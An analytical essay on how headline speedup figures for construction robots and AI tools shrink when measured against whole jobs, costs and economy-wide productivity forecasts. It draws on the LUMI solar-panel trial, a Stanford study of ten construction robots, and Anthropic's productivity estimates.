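# Why headline task speedups overstate real automation, and what that means for AI forecasts

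## Speedups, automation and forecasts of growth

SAM100, short for Semi-Automated Mason, is a bricklaying robot from the New York company Construction Robotics. Press reports in 2017 put its output at 3,000 bricks a day, compared with an average of about 500 for a human bricklayer, and Fox News (2017) reported that it builds walls six times faster than a person. The Real Deal's *Could a brick-laying robot disrupt the construction industry?* (2018) gives its pace as one brick every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, 3,000 bricks take a little over seven hours, which leaves about 55 minutes of an eight-hour day for all refills, moves and stoppages.

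The six here is a headline speedup, the ratio of a machine's speed to a person's on one task. The person's speed is the baseline. The ratio alone isn't enough to work out how much sooner or more cheaply a building goes up. Brickwork is one of many trades on a site, and the contractor pays about $500,000 for the robot and still pays the mason who works beside it.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A program that drafts a contract in two minutes has a large headline speedup over a lawyer, and many people now use such figures to forecast how fast whole economies will grow.

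### From a task to an economy

Economists who study technology treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A firm combines many jobs with equipment and customers, and an economy is the sum of its firms. The gain from speeding up a task can shrink at each step from task to job to firm to economy.

A speedup on one task shrinks when measured across the whole job, because the worker has other things to do. The AI company Anthropic estimates that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If that part took no time, the whole job would go only about 1.3 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The gain depends on the share of time a task takes up, and the number of tasks a machine can do is a poor guide to that. In Anthropic's January 2026 study of how people use its Claude models, data entry workers had only two of their nine tasks covered, yet they ranked among the most affected occupations,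 because reading and entering data fills most of their day. Microbiologists had half their tasks covered but ranked lower than that share suggests, because their longest task is hands-on work with laboratory equipment.

Speeding up one person's job may not speed up the firm as much, because the work also depends on other people. A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it and sit in meetings, as the economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026). In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) describe a human resources employee who has to settle the official start date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of the facts contradict each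 other, and some are confidential. Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty, and they argue that a machine can get much better at handling the technical difficulty of a task without getting better at handling the organisational difficulty.

Firms also take time to learn how to spend money well on a new tool. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly limited to buying subscriptions. They also found a gap between perceived productivity gains and those visible in revenue, which they attributed mainly to delayed revenue.

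The effect of an AI tool on national output depends on how many firms adopt it and how much of the economy they make up. A large gain in software companies would raise output less than a modest gain across health care, retail and construction. Imas first wrote that the gains found in studies of single tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, but in March 2026 he added that the newest US data seemed to him to contain the first signs of them.

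The rungs can also add to the gain. A firm that redesigns its work around a machine can gain more than the machine's speed on the old task would suggest, as happened with electrification, and cheaper output can bring in more customers. Still, some evidence suggests that gains usually shrink. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains from AI on single tasks usually run from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The workplace gains are noticeably smaller even before the effects of the upper rungs.

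### Speeding up a task, automating it, automating a job

Speeding up a task means cutting the time it takes. A nail gun speeds up carpentry, but a carpenter still has to use it. Automating a task means removing the person from it, even if the task then takes longer. A dishwasher is slower than someone washing by hand, but people buy dishwashers because they free up time. Automating a job is much harder, because one or more machines must take over every task in it that still needs doing.

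The bricklaying robot SAM100 automates some of a mason's tasks by picking up bricks, applying mortar and placing them. In 2017 a human partner still had to smooth the mortar before the next bricks went on, so the mason's job remained, but with a different mix of tasks. Zachary Podkaminer of Construction Robotics did not expect fully automated construction sites "for decades, if not centuries".

AI software shows the same mixture. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations with Claude from November 2025 as augmentation, where the person works through the task with the model, and 45% as automation, where the person hands the task over. Even the 45% are automated tasks, not whole jobs, since a person still started each one and presumably used the result.

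"Speedup" also means different things in the two fields. For a robot, it usually means the machine's pace divided by a person's pace. Anthropic divides the time a person would need alone by the time the person and the AI need together, so cutting an hour to ten minutes is a speedup of six. Anthropic's ratio therefore includes some human time, unlike SAM100's speedup of six, but it excludes any checking or repair after the conversation ends.

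### What goes into a growth forecast

Economists and others who forecast growth from AI start with evidence about tasks, and benchmarks are the most plentiful source. A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score normally measures how many problems a system solved, or how well it solved them. Calculating a speedup also requires an estimate of how long the same problems take a person.

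Benchmarks cover work very unevenly. In a 2025 study that Imas summarises, Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 7.6% of employment, dominated the tests, while management work got 1.4% of the coverage. Most benchmarks also give the system a clear goal, the information it needs and permission to act. Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work inside organisations, such as dependence on colleagues or scattered information. Only 118 of them (23%) claimed to include at least one. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty about AI's economic effect to the poor match between benchmarks and economic tasks. Its own test questions, drawn from real uses of language models, cover only 6.9% of the detailed work activities in the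 standard US list.

Timed trials are closer to what a forecaster needs. Researchers give the same tasks to people with and without an AI system and compare completion times. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used this method for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8% reduction in completion time.

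The forecast is usually of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value an economy adds in a year, or in one of two productivity measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook *Office of Productivity and Technology*, includes in those hours paid time spent travelling between sites, drinking coffee and waiting for stopped machines. Headline speedups generally leave such time out. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital combined, and in some versions with energy, materials and services too. A builder who buys a half-million-dollar robot and needs fewer masons has raised labour productivity, but TFP rises only if the saving outweighs the cost of the robot.

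Anthropic researchers forecast AI's effect on US productivity using 100,000 Claude conversations from autumn 2025. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with Claude's help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes alone, and Claude's help saved about 80% of that time, a fivefold speedup. The researchers matched the tasks to occupations, weighted each gain by the share of US wages that pays for that task, and added up the results, a method based on Hulten's theorem. The total was an extra 1.8% a year in labour productivity over ten years, or about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity (TFP).

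A fivefold speedup on tasks translates into less than a fifth more output per hour after a decade. The method measures gains in natural logarithms, and the logarithm of five is about 1.6, so a total gain of 0.18 over ten years implies that the affected tasks make up roughly 11% of the wage bill. The gain shrinks this much even before allowing for mistakes, and under the generous assumptions that the whole economy adopts the tools within the ten years and that nobody spends time checking the results after the conversation ends. However, the calculation holds AI at its 2025 level throughout, which lowers the estimate.

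Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026. It multiplied the time savings by Claude's rate of success on each task, which lowered the 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for its chat service and 1.0 for the interface that businesses mostly use. It then also assumed that a worker cannot easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, which lowered the figures to 0.8 and 0.6. The 1.8-point estimate covered only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times raised the forecast, without those two discounts, to about 5 points a year, a larger change than either discount made.

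*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* forecasts a gain of about 20% over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%), an average productivity boost of 175%, and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% is suspect because the paper describes its method as based on cost savings, and no task can save more than 100% of its cost. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time for each piece of work. Using 64% instead lowers the forecast to about 7%, so the same trial result gives forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly three, depending on whether it is entered as a productivity boost or a time saving.

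Other forecasts rest on judgement. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners questioned 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. Even in the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days. They still expected GDP to grow at about 2.5% a year to 2050, and at 3.5% in the rapid case. Among their reasons were slow and uneven adoption, human labour as a bottleneck, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. In effect, they were applying a large discount to what AI can do on tasks, and they had little to calibrate it with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody yet has a model with validated parameters for predicting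 effects on society from technical capability, and that even predicting a developer's productivity from an AI system's coding ability is difficult.

### Why compare AI with robots

Construction and factory robots provide some of the missing measurements because their output is physical and easy to count. SAM100, for example, records when it lays each brick, according to The Real Deal. Robot makers announce speeds publicly, and some machines have also had their results measured in field deployments on paying projects, so announced and measured figures exist for the same kind of machine. Few AI products have both. A line of code or a page of legal advice is harder to count than a brick because its quality varies and someone may have to redo it.

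The comparison also has serious weaknesses. A second SAM100 costs about as much as the first and has to be driven to the site, while a second copy of an AI model costs only the computing power to run it. Software also improves faster, though the gap is smaller in this case than one might expect. ForConstructionPros, a trade publication, reported that a retooled SAM100 laid 350 bricks an hour, compared with 150 for the original after two years on scaffolds. But that gain took a new version of the machine and applied to only one task. A better general-purpose model can be used everywhere at once and improves at many tasks together, possibly including those that were slowing the job down. For example, a model that writes code may well learn to review it, whereas a bricklaying robot will never take over the site paperwork.

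Arguments from past technology have misled sceptics as well as enthusiasts. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace much of the dispute over AI's future to differing beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. They cite the forecaster Theodore Modis, who in 2005 fitted a levelling-off curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Discounting AI speedups based on experience with robots could go wrong in the same way if it treats the failings of early machines as permanent features of work.

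The causes of the gap between headline speedups and gains on real jobs therefore matter as much to a forecaster as its size. Some causes, such as a slow early model, go away with better technology, while others, such as the share of a job that nobody has sped up, remain until someone changes the job.

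## How one deployment yields several speedup figures

The size of the gap depends on which speedup one starts from and which result one compares it with. A speedup is one rate divided by another, and a developer, a contractor and an economist will often choose different rates for the same machine on the same site.

Speedup figures for the same deployment may differ because they use different units of time. Output per machine-hour counts only the hours when the machine runs. Output per shift includes idle time but doesn't account for the number of workers. Output per person-hour, or labour productivity on that task, divides output by everyone's working time. It can rise even as the work gets slower, if the crew shrinks proportionally more than the pace does.

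The machine's speed can be its nameplate rate, which is the hourly output its designers intended, or its sustained rate, which is its average hourly output over a whole job, including stoppages. A rate measured during a good stretch late in a trial is neither of these.

The baseline can be one worker, a whole crew, an older machine or a target the developer set. For the retooled SAM100, it was the original SAM100.

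Person-hours also depend on who counts as part of the crew. Besides the people who handle the materials, a robot may need a technician on site, a driver to bring supplies, and engineers who work on its software from another country. The comparison can also use money instead of time, and a machine that halves the labour on a task saves the builder nothing if renting it costs as much as the wages it replaces.

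### LUMI at Goorambat East

LUMI, a robot from the Boston company Luminous Robotics, places solar panels on their mounting rails. It has a tracked base, an industrial arm and cameras. A person unboxes the panels, the robot finds one and lifts it into place, and workers then fasten it and tighten the bolts.

In July 2025 the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) awarded Luminous A$4.9 million to try five of these robots on two solar farms, Goorambat East in Victoria and Culcairn in New South Wales. The pilot at Goorambat East covered a block of 5,000 panels, about 1% of the farm's total, which is almost 500,000 according to pv magazine's *Autonomous robot module installation trial fast tracks Victorian solar farm* (2025). Most of the public numbers are the company's own, because they come from Hava's interview with Tenzin Crouch, the general manager of Luminous in Australia, in *Rise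 of the robots* (2026).

On its project page, ARENA gives the target as "installation efficiencies" 3.5 times those of manual work, but in its press release, ARENA (2025) says Luminous hopes to help workers install panels "up to 3.5 times faster". pv magazine Australia's *robotics company lands federal funds to scale up solar construction* (2025) also uses the second wording, with "existing labour practices" as the baseline.

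The two wordings mean different things. According to Crouch, a manual crew of six installs 600 to 700 panels per shift. Three and a half times that is 2,100 to 2,450 panels, which would take one LUMI 16 to 19 hours without a break at its nameplate rate of 130 an hour. One LUMI therefore could not be 3.5 times faster than a crew. The target makes sense only if it compares panels per person, or several robots with one crew.

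ARENA's goal for the last phase, a fleet of five robots "capable of installing 3.5MW per week", is also ambiguous. MassRobotics' *AI-Powered Robots Install Solar Panels Faster Than Any Humans* reprints a post in which Luminous's chief executive, Jay Wong, gives the farm's panel capacity as 319 megawatts, or roughly 640 watts a panel. At that size, 3.5 megawatts is about 5,500 panels. If the five robots share that total, each places about 1,100 panels a week, which a crew of six would finish in under two shifts. If each robot has to install 3.5 megawatts alone, it must run at its nameplate rate for 42 hours a week.

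### Panels per hour and per shift

Crouch told Hava that LUMI consistently placed 75 panels an hour, apparently referring to the last part of the trial. That is about 60% of the nameplate rate. Crouch attributes the shortfall to many small delays. Unboxing sometimes took longer than planned, and the cameras sometimes got the position of a panel or rail wrong, so the robot had to try again.

LUMI placed about 450 panels per shift, roughly 0.7 times the 600 to 700 that Crouch expects of a manual crew (0.64 to 0.75 across that range). A contractor who replaced one crew with one robot would finish later. The crew figure is less certain than the robot's because it is Crouch's expectation, not a count from a neighbouring block.

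The average pace over the whole job was probably even lower. Crouch described the pilot as a month-long project. If that meant 20 working days, the average was 250 panels a day, and a manual crew would have finished the block in about eight shifts. This comparison is harsh on the robot, because the pilot was meant to test the machine, and the crew lost two days rearranging pallets after the planned layout worked badly and about two more learning to work beside the robot. Hava does not report how many days the robot ran.

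### Panels per person

The manual crew of six places 100 to 117 panels per person per shift. Two people working with LUMI place 225 each, which is 1.9 to 2.3 times as many, or 2.1 times at the middle of the range. The LUMI team therefore places fewer panels per shift than the manual crew, but with two people instead of six.

That result depends on the crew being two people. Crouch describes one person fastening panels and one tightening bolts, and says the job takes less than half as many people as before. But Crouch also says a human unboxes the panels and Luminous supplies a technician with every robot it rents out. Hava does not make clear whether the unboxer or the technician is one of the two. The lower two rows of this table therefore illustrate what would follow if they were extra people.

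| People counted with the robot | Panels per person per shift | Ratio to manual crew |
|---|---|---|
| One fastening, one tightening bolts | 225 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus the technician | 150 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus the technician and a separate unboxer | 113 | 1.0 |

With four people, the gain in labour productivity disappears. This comparison may understate the robot's advantage, since the manual crew also needs someone to unbox panels. If that person is a seventh worker outside the crew of six, the manual figure drops to about 93 panels per person and the last ratio rises to 1.2.

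The technician looks like the more important case. Wong said in 2026 that Luminous still deploys its robots with safety technicians nearby, to meet its customers' safety rules, although it can monitor the robots from anywhere in the world (quoted in Pam, 2026, *Remote control robots that talk to each other are building solar farms*). So a better robot would not by itself remove the technician. Sharing technicians might remove most of that labour per robot, since counting one technician for every five robots would lower the ratio only from 2.1 to 1.9. The engineers in the United States who rewrote LUMI's software during the trial did work that also serves every later robot, so it makes more sense to treat that work as a development cost than as labour on these 5,000 panels.

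### How 3.3 and 2.1 fit together

Luminous tracked panels per person per hour, and Crouch reported an improvement of about 3.3 times "towards the end of the deployment". That is well above 2.1, though both figures compare a crew of two with a crew of six.

Two people working with LUMI place 75 panels an hour, or 37.5 each. If that is 3.3 times the manual rate, a manual worker places about 11.4 an hour and a crew of six about 68. The crew would then need roughly nine to ten hours to place its 600 to 700 panels, so the shift must be about that long. LUMI needs six hours to place 450 panels at 75 an hour, so it was placing panels for about 63% of the shift, a share engineers call utilisation. The speedup per person over the whole shift is therefore 63% of 3.3, or about 2.1.

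Hava does not give the length of the shift, so this is an inference. An eight-hour shift would not fit, because the crew would then have placed 75 to 88 panels an hour, and LUMI only 2.6 to 3.0 times as many per person-hour. The 450 panels may instead describe an ordinary day and the 75 an hour a good one, in which case the robot may have run for most of the shift at a lower speed. Either way, LUMI did not keep up 75 an hour all day. If it had, it would have placed 660 to 770 panels, more than the crew did.

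The better ratio for measuring the labour saved depends on what the two workers did in the other three or four hours. If they waited for the robot or helped move it, those hours count as labour and 2.1 is the better figure. If they left for other paid work, 3.3 is closer.

The same arithmetic may explain why Bastien Sauvet, project director at the contractor, Bouygues Construction Australia, told Renew Economy's *Future of solar* that the robots reached "installation speeds comparable to manual teams after ramp-up". Hour for hour, LUMI's 75 panels are close to the crew's 68. But Sauvet was describing three machines together, one of them a pile driver, and gave no numbers.

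In the post that MassRobotics reprints, Wong used yet another baseline, writing that LUMI had run at 103% of its target production rate. The target cannot be the 3.5 in the grant, since 3.3 is only 94% of that. It could be ARENA's goal for the first phase, more than twice the speed of conventional methods, because 2.1 per person per shift is close to 103% of two. Luminous does not seem to have published the target, so this is a guess. PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia* (2025) also reports that the robots beat their targets but gives no rate.

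The article containing Wong's post went further, saying that LUMI installed most of the farm's panels. That can't be right, because the LUMI pilot covered only 5,000 panels. PV Tech also reports that, according to the farm's owner, Engie, the robots helped construction run ahead of schedule. The LUMI pilot could have contributed very little to that, because placing every panel by hand would take about 770 crew-shifts at the middle of Crouch's range, and the pilot block accounts for eight of them.

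### Time and money

Hava says installing panels with the robot so far costs about the same per watt as manual labour. Yet installing 450 panels takes only two person-shifts with LUMI, compared with about 4.2 by hand. If wages and rental are the only costs that differ, renting the robot and its technician costs about as much per shift as two installers. In that case, labour productivity on the task doubles while total factor productivity hardly changes. Hava does not report whether the cost figure excludes ARENA's grant, which complicates the comparison.

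The cost target has the same ambiguity as the speed target. ARENA's project page gives a target of cutting the levelised cost of electricity by up to 6.2%. This is the average cost of each unit of power over the farm's life, including finance and upkeep. The press release applies the 6.2% to "solar farm costs", and pv magazine Australia applies it to construction costs. In July 2026 ARENA put the average installed cost of large solar farms in Australia at A$1.52 per watt, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s utility-scale solar costs stall at AU$1.52/W* (2026). If the 6.2% refers to construction costs, a 3.5-fold improvement in placing panels would save up to about nine cents a watt. ARENA wants the total installed cost down to 30 cents a watt by 2030.

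On one job, a rival robot's speed looks very different depending on the measure. The Chinese company Leapting ran its panel installer at Culcairn, where it took ten weeks to place almost 10,000 panels, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *Reducing risk, boosting scale*. The firm says the robot was 25% faster than manual crews and cost 30% less. But it placed only about 200 panels per working day, less than a third of what Crouch expects from a crew of six. The machine can place 60 panels an hour, so 200 is a little over three hours' work. Either the 25% refers to hours of actual placing, or the manual crews in the comparison were much smaller or slower than Crouch's.

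### What better machines would change

Luminous has a good reply to much of this. The robots at Goorambat East were among the first ten units of its first production model, and its engineers issued 27 software upgrades during the month, each to address a problem that had come up on site. Some of the earlier software had only run indoors or on flat ground. Crouch expects LUMI to reach its nameplate rate as the technology matures.

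At its nameplate speed of 130 panels an hour, LUMI would place 780 panels in the same six-hour shift, 1.2 times a manual crew's output. Output per person would be 3.6 times the manual figure with two people, almost exactly the original target. It would be 2.4 times with the technician counted and 1.8 times with a separate unboxer as well. But the workers would have to keep up with a panel every 28 seconds, instead of every 48 as they do now. Luminous is working with manufacturers on fasteners that suit robots better, and Crouch thinks such designs will take a couple of years to spread.

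The manual baseline may also move in LUMI's favour. Panels are getting larger, heavier and harder to lift by hand. Builders also struggle to find people who will stay on a remote site for a six-month contract, and many of those they find are backpackers. A builder who cannot hire six installers may rent a robot that needs only two, even at the same cost per watt. None of the speedup figures includes that benefit.

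Later projects suggest that customers see some value in the machine. *Technological revolution in construction*, from Noticias Ambientales, reports that LUMI has since worked on the 80-megawatt Lancaster solar farm and started on a project of more than 500 megawatts. Luminous also finished its trial at Culcairn, but neither that article nor Pam gives a speed for any of these sites. *Solar robotics innovators win Arena funding to build manufacturing plants* (Hill, 2026) reports that ARENA announced funding in October 2026 for Australian factories to build panel-installing robots and pile drivers.

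Better data may still come. In October 2025, Luminous and ARENA planned to release a dataset from the trial "in the coming months". As of early December 2026, Luminous does not appear to have released it, and ARENA does not appear to have published a report on the results. Luminous's web page for free project materials lists none. The project runs until August 2027. A log of when each robot ran and a list of who worked beside it would be enough to replace most of the estimates above with measurements.

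## What ten construction robots did to schedules and costs

LUMI is one machine, and most of what is public about its speed comes from its maker. Judging whether its gap is typical requires a consistent comparison of many robots with ordinary methods. The broadest such comparison appears to be *Safety, quality, schedule, and cost impacts of ten construction robots*, by Stanford engineers Brosque and Fischer (2022), which covers ten robots on 12 projects run by 11 contractors in Europe, Asia and the Americas. On average, using a robot made the work 2.3 times faster and 13% cheaper. The median speedup was only 1.4 times, and four of the ten robots raised costs.

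### How the comparison worked

Graduate students from Stanford and the University of Lima paired each robot with a general contractor (the firm that runs a building site) and one of its projects. They first checked that the robot could do the work there, for example that it could reach the ceiling. Then they compared the robot with the contractor's usual method on safety, quality, schedule and cost.

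The students calculated the time for one unit of work, such as a hole, then for one zone of the building, and then for the whole project. The larger scales include delays that timing a single hole misses, such as moving the machine or waiting for other people. An inspection drone, for instance, covered a warehouse roof 24 times faster than a person, but the inspection and repairs together were only 1.6 times faster. "Whole project" means all the work of that kind on one site, so a twofold speedup does not mean that the building opened in half the time.

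The table gives the whole-project results. A schedule ratio above one means that the robot finished sooner.

| Robot | Work | Schedule ratio | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShoulderX exoskeleton | Supporting a worker's arms overhead | 1.1 | +73% |
| Spot | Scanning rooms | 1.0 | +24% |
| SafeAI loader | Hauling earth | 0.7 | +13% |
| Hilti Jaibot | Drilling ceilings | 1.2 | +6% |
| Canvas | Finishing drywall | 2.0 | −8% |
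| TyBot | Tying reinforcing bars | 1.8 | −29% |
| Kewazo Liftbot | Lifting scaffold parts | 1.3 | −33% |
| Obayashi carriers | Moving materials | 1.7 | −41% |
| Exyn drone | Inspecting roofs | 1.6 | −51% |
| CivDot | Marking out a site | 10.3 | −84% |

Eight robots shortened the schedule, one left it unchanged and one lengthened it. Six lowered the cost and four raised it. (The paper's conclusion swaps those last two counts by mistake.)

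### One robot behind the average

CivDot, made by Civ Robotics, accounts for almost all of the difference between the mean and the median. The other nine robots average 1.4. Removing CivDot also cuts the average cost saving from 13% to 5%. The exoskeleton lowers that average, and with both removed, the saving is 15%.

Averaging ratios also gives extra weight to the largest ones. If each of the ten jobs had taken the same time by hand, the robots would have finished all ten in 73% of the total manual time, a speedup of 1.4 with CivDot included. To estimate how much time a mixed group of machines would save, a forecaster should use that figure, not the mean of 2.3. Trade reporting has tended to keep the mean. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* describes the result as "up to 2.3 times faster", which presents the mean as a maximum and leaves out the median.

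CivDot is a small wheeled robot that finds its position by GPS and sprays marks on the ground where builders need reference points. The contractor MT Højgaard needed 267 points for a pool complex in Copenhagen. That was fewer than the robot usually marks, so the students assumed three rounds of 200 points instead. They estimated that the work would take two surveyors 57 hours and the robot 5.5 hours.

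The manual figure works out to about 84 points per eight-hour day, while most crews mark 200 to 450, according to *CivDot Robot Slashes Survey Time on Construction Sites* (2025), a blog post from the software company BuildOps. At that pace, 600 points would take 11 to 24 hours, and the robot would be two to four times faster, not ten. The 57 hours may include clearing the site and setting up the surveying instrument three times, which a daily rate for an established crew might leave out. They may also be person-hours, in which case the two surveyors needed 28.5 hours and the ratio is about five. The robot's pace in the study, roughly 870 points a day, is less than a third of the 3,000 that BuildOps advertises.

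The 84% cost saving is harder to accept. Civ Robotics charged $4,500 a month, plus $300 for maintenance and $2,000 for training, or $6,800 for a job that fits in one month. If that were 16% of the manual cost, the manual job would have cost about $42,500, or more than $370 for each of the surveyors' 114 hours. The students probably counted only part of the rental, assuming the robot would be busy elsewhere for the rest of the month. That is reasonable for a firm with many sites to mark out, but MT Højgaard rented because it could not predict what its future projects would need.

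### Why time saved is not always money saved

Among these ten robots, faster work tended to be cheaper. Every robot with a ratio of 1.3 or more lowered costs, and the rest, at 1.2 or below, raised them. But among the robots that lowered costs, the time saved was a poor predictor of the money saved. Canvas halved the schedule and cut costs by 8%, while the scaffold hoist cut costs by a third with a ratio of only 1.3.

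A contractor who uses a robot saves on wages but pays for rental, training and preparing digital plans. The wage saving depends on the hours of labour removed and the local wage, while the rental cost depends on how long the robot is on site, including idle time.

Hilti's Jaibot, a tracked robot that drills holes in concrete ceilings for pipe and cable hangers, shows this most clearly. A person drives it to each zone, and it drills every hole within reach. For an Arizona health centre that needed 10,000 holes, the students assumed that the mechanical, electrical and plumbing crews would together drill 300 a day by hand, and that the robot and its operator would drill 500. At those rates the robot is 1.7 times as fast, but the ratio for the whole project was 1.2. Brosque and Fischer do not explain the difference.

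Jaibot cut labour by 76%, from 1,840 hours to 437, but the job still cost about 6% more. The saved labour was worth about $42,000 at the Arizona wage of $30 an hour. The robot rented for $15,000 a month, so renting it would save money only if the contractor returned it within 2.8 months. The 6% increase is consistent with a rental of about three months. The drilling takes only 20 working days at 500 holes a day, or about 28 at the slower pace implied by the 1.2 figure. The contractor was apparently paying for a robot that would be idle for more than half its time on site, perhaps because the three floors would not be ready at once.

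At the same prices, a one-month rental would have made Jaibot 47% cheaper than manual drilling, and a two-month rental 21% cheaper. At a higher wage of about $32 an hour, a three-month rental would have broken even. Whether Jaibot saved money therefore depended at least as much on the length of the rental and the local wage as on its speed.

Local wages also decided the result for SafeAI, a company that fits ordinary construction vehicles with sensors and software to make them self-driving. The students compared its loader with a human driver moving 700 cubic metres of earth at an apartment block in Lima. The driver would need 14 days and the robot 20. SafeAI was keeping the robot to the lower of the machine's two speeds for safety, but that can't be the whole reason for the difference, because a round trip at that speed takes about two minutes of driving and a 20-day schedule allows 11 minutes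 per load.

The conventional loader cost $22.60 an hour with its driver. The robot cost $14 an hour, plus $3 a mile and a $50 software fee. With eight-hour days and full loads, the job comes to about $2,530 with the conventional loader and $2,850 with the robot, which matches the reported 13% difference. At the same robot prices, the two would have tied if the conventional loader had cost $25.50 an hour. SafeAI's usual customers are large American mining, paving and water projects, where labour costs more than it does in Lima. If the robot had worked as fast as the driver, it would have been about 14% cheaper even in Lima.

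The Canvas robot saved a lot of time but little money. It sprays joint compound onto drywall and then sands it smooth. Conventional finishers apply several coats and wait for each to dry, while Canvas uses one layer of a different compound. Brosque and Fischer attribute the halved schedule to the shorter drying time, so the gain comes as much from the change of process as from the robot's speed. A contractor whose finishers could apply the same compound by hand might get some of that gain without a robot, though spraying a thick, even layer may require one.

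Canvas sent five to seven workers with one or two robots, while a conventional crew had about five workers. Finishing in half the time with a slightly larger crew should still remove a good part of the labour, but Canvas worked as a subcontractor, and at its weekly price the customer saved only 8%. The process also wasted 1.5 times as much material. The 8% leaves out the value of a smoother surface, which the customer got at Level 5 on the trade's scale for the price of Level 4.

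The results for Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, depend on how much scanning a site needs. Two people would take five days to scan two furnished floors of a Swedish building by hand, and Spot was no quicker. Someone has to walk it through the rooms once before it can repeat the route by itself, and the contractor needed only one scan. On a site with weekly scans, the same robot might pay for itself. Each exoskeleton cost $5,000 plus $600 for training, and the 73% figure leaves out its main benefit because the students could not put a price on the shoulder injuries it might prevent.

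### Weaknesses of the study

The students had nine weeks and relied on data from the robot makers and the contractors. Most robots had at least two independent evaluators, but two had only one. *A construction robot evaluation framework*, Brosque Markenson's (2022) doctoral thesis on the method, reports that different evaluators reached consistent recommendations for the same robot, with an average effort of 20 hours. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that the inputs were right, since the evaluators got their figures from the same companies. Hilti advertises 500 overhead holes a day, the same rate that the students gave its robot.

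Most of the comparisons in the table also seem to be projections rather than results from field deployments. Brosque and Fischer list where each project was and where the robot had been working, and the two often differ. SafeAI's loader had been working in California and CivDot in the San Francisco area, while the projects were in Lima and Copenhagen. The students applied a machine's performance in one place to a contractor's plans in another. Obayashi's carriers in Tokyo are an exception, because the company had measured them on site.

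The result also depends on which conventional method the robot is compared with. The students assumed that crews in Arizona would otherwise drill every hole by hand. But the contractor, DPR, also commonly casts fixings into the concrete before it sets, which would have left the Jaibot only about 5% of the holes to drill. Renting it for months would then not have been worth the cost.

Some of these weaknesses bias the results against the robots. Every machine was an early model, and the data end in early 2021. In the study, the scaffold hoist took 78% longer than a human chain to move the same material, but Brosque and Fischer cite newer tests in which four workers with the hoist were faster than a chain of eight to ten. The students usually assumed one operator per robot, although SafeAI expected one person to oversee several. Brosque and Fischer also published the cases where the robot performed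 worse than manual work, which a maker choosing its own case studies would have little reason to do.

### Later comparisons

Most later comparisons of time on the job fall near the median of 1.4. Comparisons of labour hours or of a single task show larger gains, and nearly all of them rely on figures from a company with a commercial interest.

Two of them concern robots from the original ten, Jaibot and Canvas. *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025), by a contractor's director of field engineering, describes a pilot on an office project in Austin, Texas. One operator laid out and drilled 355 of 378 holes in 12 working hours, or about 240 per eight-hour day. That is less than half the rate in the 2022 study, but the job was too small for the robot to reach a steady pace. The pilot still shortened the schedule by roughly two weeks, because Jaibot needs no markings on the floor and the crew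 could drill the ceiling before the floor slab was poured. Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025) reports that Canvas takes about two days for spraying and sanding that usually take five to seven, a speedup of 2.5 to 3.5 times. The increase from 2.0 in 2022 may reflect a better machine, or only that the newer figure covers less of the work.

Robots that print floor plans onto concrete now have the most comparisons with manual work. In the only one here where outside researchers timed both methods, the robot was slower overall. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) tested HP's SitePrint against manual layout three times in a room of nine square metres. The robot took 39 minutes and the manual method 35. The robot printed the layout in 23 and a half minutes, compared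 with 27 by hand, but its setup took twice as long. It needed one operator instead of two people, so labour still fell by almost half. HP charged $19.74 for the area. Including labour at the state's average wage for construction labourers, the robot cost about $34 and the manual method $26.

The same model gave very different results on a large job. BuildOps' *Construction Robotics by the Numbers* describes a drywall layout job that the contractor FL Crane estimated would have taken two workers 348 hours by hand. One worker with SitePrint did it in 44. The job went eight times faster with one-sixteenth of the labour, but the cost fell by only 61%, because rental and usage fees made up $17,202 of the $20,478 total. *Robotic Technology for Drywall Layout Insights*, a document about a hospital at Ohio State University, gives an in-between speedup of 1.7 times, with a layout robot covering 10,000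 square feet a day and manual work covering 6,000.

Hu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of construction robots for on-site lean construction*, compared three workers plastering ten flats by hand with three workers using a plastering robot in Singapore. Plastering time fell from 160 hours to 32, a ratio of five. Each method also needed 20 hours of preparation, but the paper adds those hours only to the manual side, which raises the ratio to 5.6, because the robot can plaster one room while workers prepare another. That overlap can shorten the schedule, but workers still spend the 20 hours. With preparation counted on both sides, the ratio is 3.5.

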